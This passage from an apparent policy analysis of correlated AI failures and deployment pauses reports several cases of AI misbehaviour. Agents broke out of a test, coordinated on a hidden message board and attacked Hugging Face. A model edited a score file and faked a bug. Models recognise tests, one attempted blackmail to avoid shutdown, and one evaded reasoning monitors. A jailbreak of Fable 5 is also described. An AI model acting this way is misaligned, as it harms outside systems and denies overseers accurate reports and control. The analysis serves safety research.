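
### Seven hundred agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the strongest example of many copies of a model going wrong together. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a test when they broke out of their intended environment. An investigation by the research institute METR found that about 700 of them directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

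The number of attackers doesn't by itself prove that the agents influenced one another. If each had a 58 percent chance of joining the attack, about 700 of 1,200 would join even if they never communicated. They would then have behaved alike because they had the same training and the same task, as in a monoculture. The messages suggest something like a cascade as well, in which one agent's discovery gave others the means or the reason to join. Closing the message board would interrupt the cascade but wouldn't prevent agents from behaving alike because of their shared training and task.

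On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but they decided the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The agents also reached other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI later said the behaviour had first emerged in May and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

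This was a correlated failure of model behaviour, and it harmed a few organisations. But it occurred among agents that OpenAI was running internally, not in customers' products, so a halt to public releases wouldn't have prevented it.

### The CrowdStrike failure

The most costly recent failure of this general kind involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations and some banks couldn't serve their customers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million.

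CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but it couldn't help those that had, because a computer that crashes each time it starts can't download a correction. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, often by hand. Roughly as in the earlier example of the thousand firms, the loss depended mainly on how long the last firms waited for an engineer.

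Microsoft estimated that the crashed machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The crashes did so much damage because large organisations had installed CrowdStrike's software on their most essential machines. A model that 1 percent of firms use could be just as dangerous if those firms ran airports and payment systems. A regulator could learn very little about that risk from the Census Bureau's 22 percent figure.

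Even so, the CrowdStrike outage didn't cause an economic crisis. Its estimated cost to those companies was less than 5 percent of what the US economy produces in one working day. Most organisations were back to normal within days, partly because staff could fall back on paper or on computers that didn't run the software. Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

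### Insurers

Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of those losses. Many cyber policies have low limits, or pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours. With a waiting period that long, a firm that lost access to Claude or Grok for three hours in September 2026 could not claim for lost business.

Losses that hit many clients at once cost much more to insure than independent ones. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year, and hardly ever more than $130 million. If they all come from one shared fault that occurs once a century, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must have $10 billion available. If investors want 5 percent a year to keep that money available, the insurer pays them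 $500 million a year, five times the average claims.

Some insurers have responded by leaving AI out of their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to use similar exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to apply them. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper insurers could afford a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses at once.

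Other insurers have started to sell cover. In 2025 Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that pay when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at first. An insurer can cover the losses more easily when one client's chatbot fails than when a bad update degrades every client's chatbot at once. So the exclusions are evidence that insurers take correlated losses seriously, although they may also reflect a lack of data. They don't show that large losses have occurred.

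### Infrastructure and behaviour

| Incident | What the users or systems shared | Time before anyone recognised it | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2025 | A network | Minutes | 3 to 5½ hours |
| Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, 2026 | Probably a data centre, for the first two | Minutes | Up to 3½ hours |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | A model's behaviour | About 2 days | About 2 days |
| Claude, 2025 | Software that ran the models | About 3 weeks | A further 1 to 3 weeks |
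| Irregular's tests, 2026 | A test environment | Up to 3 months | About a day |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | A model's behaviour and a message board | About 7 weeks to the first alert | Not known |

Only the GPT-4o update and the attack on Hugging Face were mainly correlated failures of model behaviour. The rest came from networks, data centres, serving software or a contractor's mistake, and engineers have long known how to guard against such problems. None of the cases involved many firms' models making the same serious misjudgement in their daily work, which is the scenario Leike's warning most readily brings to mind.

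People notice an outage within minutes because they can no longer use the service. Bad behaviour took days or weeks to recognise, even when the company responsible was looking for problems. A record made up mostly of outages may therefore reflect which failures are easy to see more than which are common. If many banks' models were misjudging the same kind of borrower today, that failure probably wouldn't be in the table.

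No incident caused economy-wide harm, and no publicly recorded loss from a language model was on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage. This is reassuring about ordinary faults, which companies have mostly corrected before they did much damage, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Even if the chance of a disaster had been 50 percent a year, there would have been about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's launch. The relevant period is also shorter than four years, because for most of that time few firms depended on models for anything they couldn't do another way.

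The recoveries were also quick partly because of what the models were doing. OpenAI could end the flattery by restoring an earlier version because GPT-4o mostly wrote answers for people to read. When agents have already sent payments or deleted records, restoring an earlier version prevents further damage, but each customer still has to repair the damage already done, much as CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their computers.

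## How well model behaviour is understood, and whether waiting would help

Leike said that nobody understood how language models worked. A pause would address that complaint only if people came to understand the models better during it. Understanding a model can mean at least three things: predicting how often it will go wrong on the inputs it receives in use, explaining its answers from the calculations inside it, or showing that the damage from its failures can't exceed some limit.

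Predicting how often a system will fail, explaining how it works and limiting how bad a failure can get can be very different things. For example, a maintenance firm can predict from old records how often a city's lifts will get stuck, and an engineer can explain how the motor works. But a separate brake limits how badly a lift can fail, because it grips the rails when the lift falls too fast, whatever made the cable break.

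Judging the argument from correlated failures requires a bound on the damage from many failures at once. A good prediction of the average isn't enough, because the thousand firms in the earlier example had the same average with and without the shared fault. A complete explanation of one model would help engineers find its faults, but it wouldn't show how many hospitals rely on it. People can sometimes set a bound without explaining the model. If 1,000 firms each let a model pay out at most $10,000 before a person checks, a shared fault can cost them at most $10 million in total before those checks. It is harder to set such a limit on advice to millions of people.

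Bowman's survey shows that model behaviour was poorly understood in 2023, when developers could forecast a new model's average error but not its skills. In a 2021 contest, professional forecasters estimated how well models would do on two tasks over the next four years, and the 2022 results already beat their forecasts for 2024. Several techniques that had seemed to explain a model's answers later proved severely misleading.

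### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Prediction has probably improved the most. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method OpenAI uses to estimate how a new model will behave. Researchers take conversations that people had with earlier models, remove identifying details, and cut each one off before the model's reply. The new model then writes the reply, and the researchers count how many replies show each kind of misbehaviour.

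OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before they could see how the released model behaved, so they could not adjust them afterwards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Their forecasting method did substantially better than the alternatives they compared it with when the frequency of a problem had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

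Replaying past conversations works least well when a model uses tools, because researchers then have to reconstruct the files or websites as they were at the time. Replay can also miss rare events, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, a replay of a million conversations has a 37 percent chance of showing no cases. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 cases daily.

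Researchers can estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts and the altered one gives it once in a hundred. A thousand attempts with the altered model produce about ten harmful answers. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a case, because the real model is 10,000 times less likely to give it. Ten such answers therefore add up to 1/1,000 of a case in 1,000 attempts, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

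Someone must specify a harm before its rate can be estimated, and the estimate treats each answer separately, so it doesn't show whether mistakes happen together. At 100 million answers a day, a rate of one in a million could mean 100 scattered mistakes every day, or none for 27 years and then a million in one day.

### Reading words that a model doesn't write

Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, has also advanced. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which shows what researchers can now explain and how much they still can't.

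A language model processes text in layers. For each word or part of a word, it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a score for each word the model might write next. The lists in the middle layers are hard to interpret because no programmer decided what the numbers should mean.

The researchers measured how a small change to a middle list would alter the words the model was likely to write, either at that point or later. They did this on 1,000 texts and averaged the results, to separate what a pattern of numbers generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular sentence. For each layer, this gave them a table of numbers, J, that translates a middle list h into the form of a final one:

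word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the list, W is the model's own conversion from lists to words, and softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The words with the largest shares roughly indicate what the model is working with at that moment. The method is called the Jacobian lens because a table of this kind is called a Jacobian in mathematics.

A reading from the lens might only reflect a calculation that happens elsewhere, so the researchers changed the patterns to see whether the answers changed too. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.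 Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

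The lens can reveal problems that don't appear in a model's answers. In one test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures.

The lens also has serious gaps. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, so "bank", "owes" and "customer" could mean that the bank owes the customer or the reverse. Some readings make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict which tasks will use the patterns it detects, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them. A model that has learned to undervalue a certain kind of loan application might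 do so automatically, and the lens could then miss a fault that many banks share.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the discovery. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache considered it an important step towards interpretability, whatever it implies about consciousness (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model, which makes them less likely to be specific to Claude. The findings explain particular steps in a model's reasoning, but they are still far from providing a bound on its failures.

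### Models that recognise tests

A test predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, and models can often tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied internally distinguished, to some extent, between test questions and ordinary ones. An outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because the model so often stated that it was being tested. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for developers, found signs of test recognition in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

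Test results can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the model may behave better than it otherwise would because somebody is testing it, or worse because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how recognising a test affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in a staged situation where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it stated that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, it stated this in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. It still refused on ethical grounds in the large majority of runs, so recognising the test explained only part of its good behaviour, but a tester who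 relied on the first result would have underestimated the risk of blackmail.

Other results are more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Another study found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. So a test isn't necessarily worthless because models often recognise it, and testers have to check how recognition affects behaviour for each model and each kind of test. Replaying real conversations helps, because models identify replays as tests about as rarely as they do real use.

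The worry about correlated failure is that many models could pass the same test for the same bad reason. Volkswagen deliberately created a similar problem when it installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected an emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly. Testing more of these cars in the same laboratory would not have exposed the problem, because they would have passed too.

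Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this reasoning has become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary text.

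The same document reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. According to Forkast, monitors that check only a model's actions also worked better on Astra. But fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, more hidden misbehaviour, or both. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and monitors miss 10 percent of the cases, while its successor misbehaves 50 times and they miss 30 percent. The successor behaves better, but undetected cases rise from 10 to 15.

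This loss matters for investigations too. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said reading the agents' written reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

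### What researchers could do during a pause

Whether waiting would help depends on what the research needs.

| Research | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Explaining internal calculations | Time, and the parameters of existing models |
| Estimating rare failures of a known kind | Computation, and often access to a model's internals |
| Comparing the mistakes of many models | Access to all of them at once |
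| Checking forecasts of misbehaviour | Conversations with the new model after release |
| Finding problems nobody has thought of | Many users with varied purposes |
| Learning how reliance on a model changes staff | Months of ordinary work with it |

Most of the work in the first three rows could go ahead during a deployment pause. Time limits this work because interpretability research lags behind released models. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, the model in many of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, about nine months before their paper appeared, and had released stronger models by then. A halt to new releases would let the research catch up with the models people use. But if training continued, developers would have new and less familiar models by the time the pause ended.

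Gathering the evidence in the last three rows requires real use, but a halt to new releases would block less of it than opponents might fear. People would go on using existing products, and researchers could replay their conversations with unreleased models, though they couldn't check their forecasts for those models until release. Withdrawing existing products would cut off most of the evidence. A halt to new integration in hospitals would stop researchers from learning how hospital staff work with a model, unless it allowed small trials.

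A pause also wouldn't give outside researchers the data they lack. OpenAI acknowledges that these researchers generally can't see private conversations, so often only developers have the most informative evidence. Public collections of chats are useful, but they don't represent all of a product's users. A rule that gave approved researchers secure access to private conversations might improve understanding more than several months of waiting.

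Six months would probably not be enough to explain how a leading model works, given that more than three years of research since Bowman's survey have only partly explained some steps. It might well be enough to measure how often today's leading models fail together. A government that wants a pause to improve understanding should therefore say which question researchers are to answer by the end, because keeping the choice open is useful only if people learn something in the meantime.

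### Faults found before and after release

If careful testing found nearly every serious fault, there would be less reason to rely on real use to find them. Some developers do catch serious problems early. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 that exposed the edited score file, the model also failed to find a bug, then decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. In another case, it silently replaced a tool's wrong answer with the correct one. In a third, it had a second AI agent approve its action, then treated that approval as a person's.

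Other faults were found only after release. Bing Chat's strange behaviour appeared after extensive testing, an OpenAI update that made its model flatter users had passed a trial with users, and Anthropic's tests missed the bugs that degraded Claude's answers. Anyone who read the right transcript could see the faults in the audit, but these later ones depended on long conversations, on users who liked the fault, or on the machines that ran the model. More months of the same tests might not have found them.

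These cases don't show what share of faults testing catches, because developers can fix problems before release without publishing them, and nobody can list the faults that remain. Two teams testing separately could give a rough estimate. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults. The total would then be about 30, of which the two teams have found 25.

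The overlap between the teams' findings gives a reliable estimate of the total number of faults only if the teams miss different things. If they use the same methods, they might find 14 of the same faults. The estimated total is then about 21, which is the number they have already found, so the model looks almost free of undiscovered faults. Testers who miss the same faults therefore also underestimate how many they have missed.

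### Research that models do themselves

A pause is less necessary for understanding model behaviour if research can speed up without one. The best recent evidence on this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which used copies of Claude Opus 4.8 as researchers. The study covered ten faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and leaks of private information, mostly in small open-weight models. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain the model, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results.

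Each fault had three to five tests. The score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a model's score from 60 to 80 percent would close half the gap to 100 percent. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, so closing 40 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another counted as 20 percent. A method that didn't improve the score on every test got zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

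The leading methods improved results on all ten faults in a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the people received $150. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

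In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 percent on a set of behavioural tests, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full process.

This is good evidence that agents can quickly reduce faults that people have already defined and learned to measure, though agents can do this without explaining the faults. It is weak evidence about unknown or rare faults, because the agents have nothing to aim at without a test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and correlated failure wasn't one of the ten faults.

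The agents' methods could make models more alike. Ninety-eight percent of their methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and 95 percent of their methods for reducing power-seeking used the same general kind of training. If every developer gave this work to similar agents, the developers' models might end up with the same repairs and remaining weaknesses.

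The agents sometimes cheated as well. Monitoring caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. No confirmed case affected a reported result. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute worry more about honest mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

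Bowkis and colleagues also raise the concern behind this debate, that agents sharing training data and parameters will produce studies that err together. If a developer has 100 studies showing that a model is safe, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the studies provide only about as much evidence as 5 independent ones (100/(1 + 99 × 0.2)). A safety report that counted them as 100 independent studies would greatly overstate the evidence for safety. In most sciences, later work would correct this, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer might deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

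### Testing many models together

Nearly all of these methods examine one model at a time. If two models each make a serious mistake on 1 percent of cases, the share of cases where both do could be anything from zero to 1 percent. Testing either model alone cannot narrow that range, so testers have to give both models the same cases and compare the results.

With many models, even the correlation between each pair doesn't show how many will fail at once. In the earlier example of the thousand firms, everybody failed on one day in 1,000. The average failure rate and the correlation would be almost the same if about 108 firms failed on one day in 11 and none failed on the other days. If engineers can repair 50 firms a day, the backlog from a bad day would then last about three days instead of 20. A test of a population of models therefore has to report how often two, ten or all of them fail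 together.

Testing should also cover products as people use them, with each firm's own instructions and documents. Testers would send the same cases to each product and weight each mistake by the harm it would do. They would then repeat the tests under conditions that might affect every product at once, such as a change in the tax rules, a false news report or an update from one developer.

Some harm appears only when the models' decisions affect one another, so testers would also need simulations in which the products share a limited resource, such as hospital beds. Finally, they would switch off the most widely used model and see how much work the organisations could still do. That test would come closest to a bound, because it would measure the damage from an outage directly, whatever the cause.

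OpenAI's replay method could supply part of such a test if several developers ran the same conversations through their models and compared the replies. They would have to protect users' privacy and show their rivals, or at least a regulator, where their own models fail. Developers could do all this without a pause, but a single major release can change the whole population of deployed models, and the results of a three-month test may describe models that many firms have already replaced. A short halt to releases and major updates would keep the models the same until the testers had finished.

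## What past halts cost, and whether they held

Companies and governments have halted AI systems several times, though never because of correlated failures. These halts give some idea of what losses a deployment pause would cause, how people would get around it, and whether anyone would use the time well.

| Halt | Decided by | What stopped | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, spring 2023 | OpenAI, after an order from a regulator | A product in use, in one country | Other AI tools, and ChatGPT by a detour |
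| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, after an order from the US government | Two models in use, worldwide | Older Claude models and rival models |
| OpenAI's most powerful models, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training | Models already released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | OpenAI | A planned release | Earlier models |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic | The start of training | Models already released |

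Of the five halts, only the Italian block and the Fable 5 suspension took away something people were using. The pause closest to Leike's suggestion would stop hospitals and banks from building existing models into new processes. None of the five did this, so they provide only indirect evidence about such a pause.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of data about people in Italy or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide sales. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and letting users object to the use of their data in training. The halt led to these privacy changes, but people learned little from it about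 how the model behaved.

The block came without warning and affected one country, so economists could treat it as an experiment. They compared the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same period:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

If Italian programmers' output fell from 100 to 94 while French programmers' output rose from 100 to 101, the estimated effect would be −7. Subtracting the French change removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally, but not the effect of other events that affected only one.

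Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the best-known result, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while the block was still in force. They followed about 8,200 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered.

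That estimate is very uncertain because few programmers publish a finished version on any given day. The usual chance was about 2.4 percent, and it fell by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the fall runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.2 points, or about a tenth to nine tenths of the usual chance. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures on two groups of users, and this was the only one of the eight results that was statistically significant. If the block had no effect, eight independent tests would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^8).

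A year later the two economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after it. They found no significant change in overall output. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers, meaning those who had opened their accounts since 2017, became more likely to produce something on a given day. Their chance of doing so rose from about 23 to 25 percent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems, but that result was only marginally significant.

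ChatGPT may have slowed beginners down by giving them faulty code, or simply by distracting them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Models write much better code now, so a block today would probably affect beginners differently.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period, following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the four-week block, during it, and for four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6 percent more. Bonabi and colleagues also found that ChatGPT raised beginners' output the most, the opposite of the earlier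 finding.

The length of the two studies may explain part of the difference. Programmers who lose a tool can still finish work they had already started, and slower learning takes weeks to show. But a four-month comparison is more likely to be affected by other events, such as the mass strikes over pensions in France that spring. The studies also measured different things. The shorter study's figures make it unlikely that the share of programmers active on a given day fell by more than about 4 percent, but programmers could have been active on as many days and done less.

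If Bonabi and colleagues are right, the average programmer lost about 1.3 days' output in a month of 20 working days. That average includes people who never used ChatGPT. If a third of programmers used it, and only they were affected, each user lost nearly four days. This is a substantial loss, but programmers were among the earliest and heaviest users, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure to the whole economy.

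The block was also incomplete. Searches for VPNs, which make a computer appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, a less detectable way to hide a computer's location, rose by about a tenth over the week. GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. The studies therefore measure the loss of one convenient tool, and a halt that removed every language model would have been more disruptive.

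### Share prices and financial analysts

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied how investors reacted to Italy's ChatGPT block. They matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms elsewhere in Europe of similar size and profitability in the same industry. They counted firms in information and professional services as highly exposed to ChatGPT, because it could help with many of their tasks. During the block, the exposed Italian firms' shares did about 9 percent worse than the comparison predicted. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

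The 9 percent fall is far too large to reflect only a month's lost work. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by about 0.6 percent, while a 9 percent fall equals about 16 months' profit. Investors must have expected lasting harm, perhaps from stricter regulation, or they were reacting to something else. The exposed firms' shares didn't noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits both explanations.

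Bertomeu and colleagues checked whether exposed firms simply react more strongly to bad news about Italy. They found no such reaction in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. But they gave larger firms more weight, and the information sector includes telecoms companies, so news about one big company could have moved the result. The figure is weak evidence of what a temporary halt costs.

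Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian firms, so any change in a firm's fortunes affected both groups. The analysts in Italy became about 11 percent less likely to issue a forecast. The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text during the block and that forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing. This version's abstract doesn't mention the 9 percent.

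Although these analysts had been able to use ChatGPT for only four months, losing it affected their work. The harm was mild because investors could still read foreign analysts' forecasts. If the foreign analysts had lost the same tool on the same day, those forecasts would have got worse too.

### What outages can measure

Outages are another way to measure dependence, because they are usually unplanned, happen repeatedly and leave users little time to find an alternative. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in shares fell while ChatGPT was down. The fall was larger for firms that had just released news, which is when investors would have the most to read. Some investors were evidently using ChatGPT to decide what to buy and sell.

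A fall in activity during an outage may not mean that anyone lost much. An investor who waits an hour and then makes the same trade has only postponed it. To distinguish delay from loss, researchers would have to check whether activity later rose above normal. If a programmer usually writes 10 lines an hour, writes none during a one-hour outage and then writes 10 extra that evening, she has lost no output.

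Short outages can also hide dependence. A hospital may cope for an hour by letting patients wait, but not for a week. During a month-long block, people find other tools, so the measured loss shrinks. To learn how much it depended on a model, an organisation would need to see what happened after an hour, a day and a month, and what its staff used instead.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

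The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Verification would have been especially difficult for requests sent through the API. When a bank's software sends a request, the model's developer can identify the bank's account but usually doesn't know which clerk or customer typed the question.

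The withdrawal took a few hours. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) described a script he wrote to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received its last answer just before 9:58 p.m. and, at 9:59, an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. All of Anthropic's other models remained available.

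The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that many less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the suspension kept very little from hackers. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was small, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

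During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after its withdrawal.

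This halt produced more than Italy's did because everyone knew what had to change before it could end. Developers can train a classifier against one known technique in a few weeks. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious such a bypass is. The scale would consider how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first of these. Such a scale might have led to a repair without a worldwide withdrawal, although the government might have scored the technique differently.

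The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. If it wrongly blocks 1 percent of them, and the mistakes are independent, an agent that makes 50 requests to complete a task has a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of having at least one answered by the older model. Because every customer gets the new classifier at about the same time, repairing a safeguard can also make many products worse at once.

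### A halt as a common shock

An abrupt halt can cause correlated failures, because it affects every firm that depends on the model at once. It makes little difference to those firms whether a regulator, a developer or a broken data centre causes the halt. Fable 5's withdrawal did limited damage partly because the model was three days old, and few firms could have dismissed staff or redesigned their work around it by then. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years could have caused the kind of disruption a pause is supposed to prevent.

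In the earlier example of the thousand firms, engineers could repair 50 firms a day. If a regulator withdrew the firms' model overnight, and each firm needed an engineer to install a replacement, the firms would lose 10,500 firm-days of work in total. With 20 days' notice, the engineers could move every firm to another model before the withdrawal, and the loss could be close to zero.

Giving notice works poorly if the model is already doing serious harm, because the harm continues for another 20 days. A regulator could instead set different deadlines for different uses. It might order firms to immediately stop letting the model send payments, but give them a month to replace it in drafting letters. Halting new integration doesn't cause this problem, since nobody loses a system they already rely on.

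Older models are useful as a fallback for the same reason. Anthropic's customers could switch to Opus 4.8 within minutes if their software allowed it. But an older model from the same developer may share the fault that caused the halt, and it runs on the same company's servers. Opus 4.8 protected customers in June because the government was concerned about Fable 5's hacking ability and its order did not restrict anything else.

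### Holds that companies chose

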